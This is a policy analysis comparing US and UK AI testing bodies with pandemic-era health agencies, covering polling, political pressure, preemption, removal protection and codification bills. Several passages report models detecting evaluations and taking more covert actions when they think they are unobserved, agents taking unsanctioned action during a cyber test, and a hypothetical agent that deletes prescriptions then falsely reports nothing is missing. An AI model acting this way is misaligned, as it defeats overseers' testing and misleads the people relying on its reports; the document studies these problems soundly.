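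The biggest difference is in what the public can read. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests on the most advanced models. In 2026 UK AISI published cyber results for leading models whose weights anyone can download, including China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it has also reported on American models. In an incident report, it disclosed a serious failure of its own, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. The CDC took far longer to fully explain to the public what had gone wrong with its COVID-19 test kits.

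UK AISI is also closer to the head of government than CAISI was for most of 2026. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to other regulators' work. UK AISI still publishes despite its ties to political leaders and the intelligence services, which suggests that CAISI could also keep publishing under its new reporting line.

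Britain may also find openness easier because most of the models UK AISI tests come from American or Chinese companies, so a bad result seldom hurts a British business. But the institute's freedom to publish depends largely on ministers' goodwill, since a British government would probably face few legal obstacles to keeping the findings secret. Bills in Congress would write CAISI's duties into law, but none had passed when Transformer compared the two bodies in the summer of 2026.

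## Which parts of the pandemic experience carry over to AI testing bodies

The health agencies became partisan through pressure on their findings, their own errors, a split in public trust, the loss of staff and new legal limits. AI testing bodies have experienced only some of these, in a different order and for partly different reasons.

### Pressure came before any backlash

Political interference is one part of the pandemic experience that carries over to AI testing bodies. In 2020, political appointees delayed and reworded CDC reports and pressured the FDA over what it approved. CAISI has already faced similar interference, with a pause in its public reports and the loss of two directors within four months.

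CAISI came under pressure without a public backlash. In June 2026 few people outside the industry had any opinion of it, and most voters wanted more government testing of AI. But some powerful people cared about the results, including security officials who feared that attackers would learn from them and a White House in dispute with one of the companies being tested. The CDC was in much the same position in February 2020, when Nancy Messonnier's warning moved the stock market before most Americans had any quarrel with the agency. A testing body therefore can't rely on public anger as an early sign of pressure.

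Outsiders will also find it harder to notice pressure on CAISI than on the CDC. The CDC's journal comes out every week, so people can see when an article is late. CAISI has no publishing schedule, and nobody outside the government knows which reports it would have released in the summer of 2026. There is still no evidence that anyone changed CAISI's results, which is the more serious charge against the appointees of 2020.

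### How an evaluation can mislead

The CDC sent out a faulty test, and officials overstated what they knew about masks and about infection after vaccination. CAISI has made no comparable public error, so the comparison holds only in part. But there is a considerable risk that it will make one, because evaluations can mislead in several ways.

Some tests make a model look more dangerous than it is, as CAISI's test of Kimi K3 on an undefended network may have done. Other tests miss dangers, because a few testers working for a few weeks won't try everything that millions of users will. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers thought Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but Amazon's researchers found a way around some of them within days of the model's release. They could both be right, since strong safeguards can still have gaps. But if CAISI had published its praise on release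 day, it would have had to explain the workaround within the week.

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. In June 2025, Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* highlighted a finding by Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models, that models "often know when they are being evaluated". Earlier, Joe Needham and colleagues had given models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92.

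Recognizing a test changes how models behave. Later in 2025 Apollo and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were in a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they report that the models took fewer covert actions against their instructions when the thought was present and more when it was absent. Anthropic met the same problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test.

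In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn in training to recognize tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it. In that case, there may be no one to blame and no specific code to remove.

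Reassuring test results are weaker evidence than alarming ones, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. If a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack, it has that ability whether or not it suspected a test. If it refuses to help with an attack, or leaves its monitoring alone, the testers have learned only how it behaves when it may suspect one. Yet the reassuring results are the ones a company most wants to quote. Rochelle Walensky had to take back her claim that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus" because she had presented a good result as a guarantee. A testing body that calls a model "safe" takes the same risk, which it can mostly avoid by reporting which behaviour it saw under which conditions.

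### Trust by party

By late 2021 Republicans and Democrats held nearly opposite opinions of the CDC. Opinions of CAISI have not split this way, and supporters of both parties mostly agree that AI is dangerous. But they disagree about whether to trust the government to deal with it, so this part of the pandemic experience carries over partially.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, has the most detailed figures on particular rules. The institute favours regulation and recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels, so the small gaps it found between the parties are probably more reliable than the high levels of support. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a progressive polling project. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026)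 reports an AP-NORC survey with a stronger sample, 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the whole population. Of the four, only Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares trust in the government under two presidents.

| Poll | What it counts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Would authorize the federal AI testing office | 67% | 66% |
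| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Want mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% |
| Labow, September 2026 | Think AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | The same | 74% | 61% |

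Majorities of both parties want testing and regulation, and the gap between them almost disappears when pollsters ask about a specific rule. Other pollsters have found similar support. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but that more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

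After Trump returned to office, Republicans replaced Democrats as the party with more trust in the government to regulate AI. The shift had begun by March 2025, two months into his second term, when a separate Pew survey found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Tech Brew (2025). Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Some of the shift reflects the ordinary tendency to think better of a government run by one's own party. But Democrats also lost confidence in AI companies between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans gained some, which a change of president doesn't directly explain.

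In March 2020 the parties were seven points apart on the CDC. By February 2026 they were already 13 points apart on the government's ability to regulate AI, before any AI disaster had affected most people's lives. The comparison is imperfect because the AI question was about the whole government rather than a named agency. Still, a testing body widely seen as part of the administration would enter a crisis with less goodwill from the other party than the CDC had.

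Most people probably have no opinion of CAISI because they have never heard of it. Pollsters have mostly asked about an agency that doesn't exist yet. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in battleground areas overwhelmingly want a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. When Navigator Research asked people to choose three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside government and industry, and 33% picked a new agency like the FDA. In a Harvard poll covered by MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74% wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

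CAISI's obscurity protects it for now, since nobody campaigns against an office that voters don't recognize. But that obscurity would be a weakness in a crisis. John Bullock found in experiments that party cues matter less when people have other information, and almost nobody knows anything about CAISI. Whoever first explained it to the public, whether a president or an angry chief executive, could strongly influence what people thought of it.

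Partisan cues about AI testing would most likely concern competition with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a *Politico* poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind, and Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar difference in the AP-NORC data, where Republicans were more eager than Democrats to compete with China and less eager to limit environmental harm. A Republican voter who wants safety tests could therefore turn against the testers if told they were helping China.

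### What the midterm campaigns showed

By the autumn of 2026, neither party had established itself as the one voters trusted more on AI. In a September *New York Times* and Siena poll, voters trusted Republicans over Democrats to handle AI by 42% to 40%, a gap within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side would do better.

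Campaign money also crossed party lines. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded mainly by the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which received large donations from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that each network ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Their biggest fight was in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

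John Zaller argues that the opinions of two parties' supporters move apart when their leaders disagree. In 2026 voters heard candidates of both parties promise to control AI, but both parties also had candidates who took the industry's money, so voters had no clear cue to follow.

The election results may begin to change that. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the Democrats backed by Public First won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Another group of committees, which aims to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry, targeted ten industry-friendly candidates, mostly Republicans, and all ten lost. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of a Democratic wave. Republican politicians could still conclude that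 backing AI safety did not help them.

How much voters cared is also uncertain. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll asked about AI and data centres in one question, and many people dislike data centres because of their effect on electricity bills. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. A testing body has nothing to do with where companies build data centres, but people angry about them could still turn against it, much as people angry about closed schools turned against the CDC.

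### Losing people to better offers

The health agencies lost many of their leaders and specialists to harassment, exhaustion and dismissals. This pattern partly carries over, because CAISI has lost leaders too, but the people who test AI models have stronger reasons to leave voluntarily.

Ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year. An experienced researcher at a leading AI company earns several times that, much of it in shares. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had been testing. County health officers who resigned in 2020 had no comparable job offers. AI testers also haven't faced anything like the crowds that gathered outside health officers' homes, probably because they haven't closed any schools.

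A draft House bill from June 2026 would let CAISI pay "critical technical experts" above the usual limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also raise the centre's budget to $100 million a year, about ten times the Associated Press's figure for 2026.

Hiring from AI companies also exposes testing bodies to accusations of bias. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned by working for a company that builds one. The White House reportedly removed Collin Burns partly because he had worked at Anthropic, and a future administration might be equally suspicious of a former OpenAI employee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made much the same argument about the industry ties of the CDC's vaccine advisers, on thin evidence. The charge would be easier to support against AI testers, since many come from the industry and may hope to return.

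Losing a few specialists also does more damage to a small office. When the CDC dismissed its lead poisoning specialists, the rest of the agency kept working. If the three or four people at CAISI who understand how to test AI models for biological weapons risks left in one year, it might have to stop that testing altogether, and the public would hardly notice.

### Legal limits and the fight over state laws

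Courts narrowed health agencies' emergency powers, and about half the states cut those of their own health officials. This has not carried over to CAISI or UK AISI so far, because neither has any power to take away. The EU's AI Office can order a model off the market, so it is much more exposed to a legal backlash.

The nearest American counterpart is the campaign for preemption, in which Congress would bar states from making their own AI rules. In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill, tying it to federal broadband grants to fit the rules for such bills. Transformer reported that the left-wing Democrat Elizabeth Warren objected, as did Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known supporters in the House, who said it would destroy federalism. 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the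 moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The House draft of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that, in return, large developers would have to hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI and publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the minimum that state laws now set into a "federal ceiling". A commission of House Democrats also rejected the bill.

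State bans on local health orders, such as Iowa's and Montana's, also limited how strict local rules could be. In both disputes, people who usually defend local government wanted to overrule it when it regulated more than they wanted.

The two campaigns differ in most other respects. Many voters were glad when states restricted local health officers, who had already closed businesses and required masks. The push to preempt state AI laws comes largely from the industry and began before most of those laws had taken effect. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does. Legally, a state can generally take back powers it has given to its counties, but the president can't cancel a state law by order, so preemption needs an act of Congress or a court ruling.

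Supporters of preemption have a better argument than Iowa's legislators did. A county's mask rule mostly affects people in that county, but a company sells the same model in every state, so one large state's rules can in practice bind the whole country. The House draft would also strengthen CAISI by writing it into law and funding it, whereas the health laws mostly moved powers from experts to elected politicians.

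Preemption could still hurt the testers indirectly. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. If Congress replaced such laws with something weaker, testers would lose evidence about what goes wrong after a model's release. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption, although Trump would have to sign it. Mandatory testing would give CAISI or some other agency real power for the first time, which courts and legislatures could then cut back.

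### Why the quarrels will be different

Most CDC guidance was not binding, but people still blamed the agency when a school board cited it. AI testing bodies don't issue orders to the public either, and they could be blamed in the same way if a minister cites an evaluation to take a model offline, or if a hospital cites one to justify buying a model.

In AI testing, the parties with the most at stake are a few large companies, whereas pandemic rules affected millions of parents and restaurant owners. Instead of shouting at public meetings, companies can use lobbyists and lawyers, fund campaigns, and give a testing body less time with their next unreleased model. CAISI and UK AISI test with the companies' consent, so they have reason to stay on good terms with them. The CDC needed no such consent to study the virus. Pressure on AI testing bodies is therefore likely to be quieter than in 2020,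 and to push them towards leniency more often than towards public confrontation.

Much of the evidence from AI testing is secret, often for good reasons, such as a flaw that the developer hasn't yet fixed. But an honest tester can't defend itself with evidence it has to keep secret. When Germany's public health institute blacked out one name in a document, it had nothing to hide, yet the redaction made an internal decision look like an order from a minister. A testing body that kept whole reports secret would have to ask for a great deal of trust.

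AI harm may also never show up as a daily count. In 2020 anyone could look up the number of COVID deaths, and researchers later used death records to compare Republicans with Democrats and strict states with lax ones. When a test leads a company to fix a model before release, nobody sees the attack it prevented. If testers warn of a danger and nothing happens, critics can call it a false alarm, and the testers may be unable to prove otherwise. Without such counts, bad testers can also escape blame, because nobody can show that their reassurances led to deaths.

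### A hypothetical: sixty days without a model

In a hypothetical case set in March 2027, a software agent built on a popular American AI model is tidying pharmacy records for a hospital chain. It deletes current prescriptions along with old ones, then reports that nothing is missing. Nine patients die before anyone notices. About 100 million people use the same model for other things. The government wants the model taken offline for 60 days while investigators find out what happened.

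CAISI would almost certainly not announce the halt, since it has no power to order one. The news would probably reach the White House through the new Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that at the group's first meeting, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, was assigned to set up a way to report incidents. The commerce secretary might then send a letter, as Howard Lutnick did in June 2026, or the president might announce the halt. Reporters would quickly ask whether CAISI had tested the model. If it had, and had privately told the company that it found no serious problems, that finding would leak.

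The company would bear the largest cost. If it earned $30 billion a year from the model, it would lose about $5 billion in sales over 60 days. The harm to customers would vary. A student could switch to a competitor's chatbot the same evening, while parents could not replace a closed school that quickly. A small firm that had built its only product on the model might need months to rebuild and retest it. Rival companies would gain, and some people would suspect that they had asked for the halt.

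People would take their first cues from the president and the company. If a Republican president halted a company he had already quarrelled with, many Democrats would call it revenge, even those who had spent years asking for tougher rules, and many Republicans who dislike regulation would defend it. If a Democratic president did the same to a company run by a Republican donor, most people in both groups would probably switch sides. The company could also show its own account to 100 million users as soon as they opened the app, which no restaurant or church could do in 2020. By the second week, someone would point out that Chinese models were still available.

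CAISI's test results would then matter to both sides for reasons unrelated to their quality. Opponents of the halt would cite the favourable finding as proof that the model was safe, and supporters would cite it as proof that the testers were incompetent or too close to the industry. The nine deaths wouldn't settle the argument, because the company could fairly ask why the hospitals had given a software agent permission to delete prescriptions without a backup.

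If the company went to court, its best argument would be that no law clearly lets the government take a model away from Americans. Export law covers only foreigners, so a company that could check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June, might keep serving US citizens. If the government claimed a wider power, judges would probably ask whether Congress had clearly granted a power of such economic importance, as they did with the CDC's ban on evictions. The company might also make a free speech argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though courts may not treat a working model the same way.

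The government would have some advantages. Export-control law exempts officials from most of the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, and judges hesitate to overrule a claim of national security in the first days of an emergency. The company might also decide not to sue, because it would want the government as a customer and need its goodwill for the next release. A 60-day halt could expire before an appeals court ruled. The case might then become moot, as the case about masks on planes did, and leave the next administration just as unsure of its powers.

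### The case for aviation and nuclear power

Critics of the pandemic comparison have a strong argument. The CDC became a partisan target because its advice changed how everyone lived for two years, on questions where science could not settle what was right. A testing body measures products made by a few companies, so on this view it is much more like a team of safety engineers than a health department, and people who expect a culture war will prepare for the wrong problem.

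The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the alternative. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and the company had played down new flight software that helped cause both crashes. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. The United States followed on 13 March, when Trump announced the grounding himself. The plane did not carry US passengers again until the end of 2020.

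The Boeing 737 MAX crashes led to almost none of the pandemic's politics. Republicans and Democrats did not split over whether the plane was safe. In December 2020, while state legislators were drafting bills to weaken health officers, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. The FAA's problem was that it depended too much on Boeing, the company it regulated. CAISI could easily go wrong in the same way, because it relies on companies for access to models, information about them and many of its recruits.

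CAISI both tests American models and advocates for their makers, and the history of nuclear power suggests that this double role is risky. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and critics argued that it neglected safety for the industry's sake. Congress split it up and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants, somewhat like the standards body that the Super Intelligence Force may let AI companies create. Unlike the nuclear body, the AI body would not have a government regulator with legal powers behind it.

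These comparisons have limits too. Investigators can usually learn from the wreckage why an aircraft crashed, and engineers largely agree on what makes an aircraft safe. Unlike aircraft, AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Technical work did not keep politicians away from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission either. Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. AI already affects many more parts of life than aircraft or reactors do, including jobs and schoolwork, so a dispute about it could spread much as the one about COVID-19 did.

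The FDA may be the closest comparison. The Institute for Family Studies quotes Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, as saying that AI models should be released only after they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". CAISI can't approve or refuse anything, so the comparison fits a future licensing agency better than it fits CAISI. But the FDA's daily work resembles model testing, since both involve a few companies, confidential data and a technical judgement about how much evidence is enough. In surveys by Melchinger and colleagues, the public kept its confidence in the FDA through the pandemic, despite the pressure on the agency, but lost much of its confidence in the CDC.

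## Which safeguards could protect an AI testing body

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was able to rename the US AI testing centre and change its purpose in June 2025 because no statute defined it. Writing the centre, now called CAISI, into law would take that power away from the secretary. Three proposals in Congress would do this, but none would stop the government from dismissing the centre's director or keeping its findings secret.

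### What the codification bills contain

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has advanced furthest. According to the House Science Committee, its members approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026, after adding duties such as tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. Under that month's draft, the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoints the director. The draft requires the director to have suitable experience but doesn't provide for a fixed term, a Senate vote or protection from removal. A clause headed "optional publication" lets the director release evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate".

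The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the broader draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the centre more duties. Besides licensing outside auditors, the centre would refer possible violations to the attorney general and would have to publish regular summaries of the auditors' findings. By the summer Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the whole draft, and Transformer reports that its preemption of state laws had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as drawn from the larger draft. The bill covers audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, and has sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national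 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) offers the least protection. It would set up a centre inside NIST to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI, but it has no rule on who leads the centre. Companies would decide which of the information they supplied was confidential.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | Future of AI Innovation Act |
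|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Not specified |
| Limit on dismissal | None | None | None |
| Publication | Optional | Required only for summaries of outside audits | Optional, for aggregated and anonymized information |
| Money for the centre | $20 million a year | $100 million a year, plus fees | No sum given |
| When the centre's mandate ends | After five years | After three years | No date given |

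All three have stalled. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The American Institute of Physics' page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on that bill after the committee's vote on 25 June. The Senate bill was still in committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Its 2024 version cleared the committee, but its sponsors failed to get it into the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

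### What codification would and would not have changed

If the AI Security and Innovation Act had been law in April 2026, the Commerce Department could still have replaced Collin Burns with Chris Fall. Officials could also have told CAISI to stop publishing, and the secretary could have dismissed a director who refused. But closing the centre or taking away its duties would have required an act of Congress.

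The bill might also have given Fall more say over Anthropic's models in June. It would include the director in any formal White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would help only if there was a formal process, but a few people close to the president settled the dispute over Fable and could have done so without one.

Similar laws protected the post of CDC director and the role of the vaccine panel, ACIP, but they did not prevent Susan Monarez's removal as director or Kennedy's dismissal of 17 panel members. Public Health England had no such legal protection, so British ministers could abolish the whole agency.

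A codified centre can also run out of money. Authorizing $20 million allows Congress to spend that much but doesn't require it, so a hostile majority could provide far less each year without repealing the law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule caps the sum at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, a little better. The bill would also let the centre pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, which is still far below what AI companies offer.

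Some clauses in both House texts could do harm. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company provided, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies will share more on those terms. But a company could argue that test results for its unreleased model count as information it provided, and so block an embarrassing report. Congress could prevent this by stating that the centre's own findings do not belong to the company.

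The AI Security and Innovation Act would also write CAISI's double role into law by directing the centre both to measure risks and to "ensure continued leadership" by the United States in AI. Congress ended a similar arrangement for nuclear power in 1975. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth.

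### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Legal protection from being fired would let a director refuse an improper order and keep the job. The Constitution gives the president "the executive Power" but contains no rule on when the president can dismiss officials. The Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress gave dozens of other agencies similar protection.

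In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overturned the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who carry out the law use the president's power, so the president must be free to remove them. Otherwise, he argued, voters would not know whom to blame when officials used that power badly. He added that agencies shielded from the president do not escape politics, because Congress gains influence over them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

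Roberts left some room for independent bodies. He wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited an earlier case on powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. CAISI investigates and informs, and the AI Security and Innovation Act would deny it any power to regulate. But CAISI is part of an executive department, makes agreements for the government and works for security agencies, so judges would probably treat its head as the president's subordinate.

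The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) calls the room that Roberts left for independence "dark and small". A testing body that worked for Congress would have a better chance. At the Government Accountability Office (GAO), for example, the head serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove them. Such a body could test models and publish results, but it could not enforce the law and would probably hear less from the intelligence agencies.

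The justices treated the Federal Reserve differently. On the same day, they cited the bank's "unique historical status and role" in refusing to suspend an order that had reinstated one of its governors, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Reserve's defenders could point to national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, but an AI testing body has no such history.

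Congress might still be able to protect a more junior official. The law distinguishes principal officers, who head agencies, from inferior officers, who exercise real authority under a principal officer's supervision. CAISI's director would probably count as an inferior officer, or just an employee. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit when inferior officers appointed by department heads could be fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the new ruling did not explicitly address inferior officers. Bednar's *Slaughter's Silence* (2026) argues that the ruling, properly read, covers only principal officers. But Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates", and Bednar expects the administration to claim that the word covers everyone.

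The Great American AI Act proposes letting CAISI license and discipline auditors. Giving CAISI more power of this kind would make its head harder to protect from dismissal, because the agency would then plainly be carrying out the law.

The heads of the CDC and the FDA never had protection from removal, so the pandemic did not directly test that safeguard in the United States. It would have helped Monarez, but it would equally have protected a director who handled the test kits badly or kept schools closed too long. That is a serious objection for anyone who thinks the agencies overreached.

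Protection for ordinary staff may matter more, since they run the tests and write the reports. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation. In a 2024 survey, 72% thought they could. Fear of retaliation had kept some CDC and FDA employees from reporting interference.

### A legal duty to publish

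Congress has more freedom to regulate an agency's procedures than its staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies do their work. A duty to publish would be a similar rule and would address what happened to CAISI in June 2026.

Congress could require CAISI to announce each evaluation when it begins and to publish the results within 30 days of the model's release. CAISI could still withhold details that would help an attacker, such as a working jailbreak, but not an overall score or an unflattering conclusion. An official who withheld details would have to give a signed, written reason, set a date for reviewing the decision, and send the full text to members of both parties on the relevant committees.

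The Great American AI Act has a rule like this for companies. A developer that blacks out part of a safety report would have to describe what kind of material it had removed, explain why and keep the original for at least five years. The draft has no matching rule for CAISI, whose director could redact its audit summaries as he or she "determines necessary". Congress could extend the developers' rule to CAISI.

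The health agencies' experience supports this design but does not prove it would work. A fixed schedule made delays at the CDC's weekly journal visible, and an unexplained redaction by Germany's public health institute led people to suspect an order from a minister.

A duty to publish needs someone who can enforce it. Medical groups could challenge Kennedy's vaccine panel because the law on advisory committees gave them grounds to sue. If only the attorney general could enforce CAISI's duty to publish, a president who opposed publication could tell the attorney general not to enforce it. Judges would also hesitate to overrule an official who cited national security.

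Officials could also get around a duty to publish results. A White House aide could ask for softer wording before the deadline, or a nervous director could order a narrower test that was unlikely to find anything. Keeping drafts and recording every outside request for a change would make this riskier. Companies could also stop sharing models with testers who had to publish unfavorable results, so the duty would work much better if developers had to allow testing.

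### Standards that testers fix in advance

The FDA could defend its 2020 vaccine standard partly because it had set the standard before anyone knew the trial results. An AI testing body could likewise publish its methods before it receives a model, including the tests, the number of attempts the model gets at each task, the safeguards in place and the score that would count as a serious cyber capability. A company could then not complain that the testers had moved the threshold to hurt it, and the testers could not quietly lower it to help a favoured company. The AI Security and Innovation Act would take a small step in this direction by requiring the centre to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the AI systems it covers. Under Trump's executive order, the government instead uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count.

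Fixed tests go out of date faster in AI than in medicine. Developers can train a model on a published test, and the model may recognize it. The testers could publish the scoring rules but keep the questions secret, and announce any change of method before the next model arrives.

A risk threshold set in advance can still rest on a value judgement. The Great American AI Act would have auditors assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which it defines as low enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. It counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. An auditor can estimate the chance of such an event, but deciding how much medical research would have to speed up to justify that risk is a value judgement. Congress or an elected administration should set the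 limit, and the auditors should report how a model compares with it.

### Separating the assessment from the restriction

CAISI can't order restrictions, so it already leaves those decisions to others. This separation protects testers from blame for restrictions they did not impose, and lets them report a danger without having to weigh the downsides of a shutdown.

During the pandemic, politicians blurred the line between expert advice and political decisions. British ministers said they were "following the science," and the Trump administration expelled migrants in the CDC's name. To keep the two separate for AI, a law could require whoever restricts a model to publish the testers' assessment unaltered, along with a separate explanation of the decision. Australia now similarly separates its disease control agency's advice from governments' decisions.

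In June 2026 the separation left the testers with little influence. If a minister must publish the testers' assessment, he at least has to explain any disagreement with it. He could still act before asking for one, so the law would need to require an assessment within a few days of any emergency restriction.

Separation can also go too far, because the ban on using company information to regulate that company would apply even if the information showed that its model was dangerous. An exception for imminent threats to life would solve that, though companies might then share less.

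### Emergency powers that expire

Congress could give the government a narrow power to suspend a dangerous model. Each suspension would end after 30 days unless lawmakers renewed it. Clear wording in the law would answer judges' main objection to the CDC's eviction ban and OSHA's vaccine rule, which was that Congress had not clearly authorized them. It would also improve on Lutnick's unpublished letter to Anthropic.

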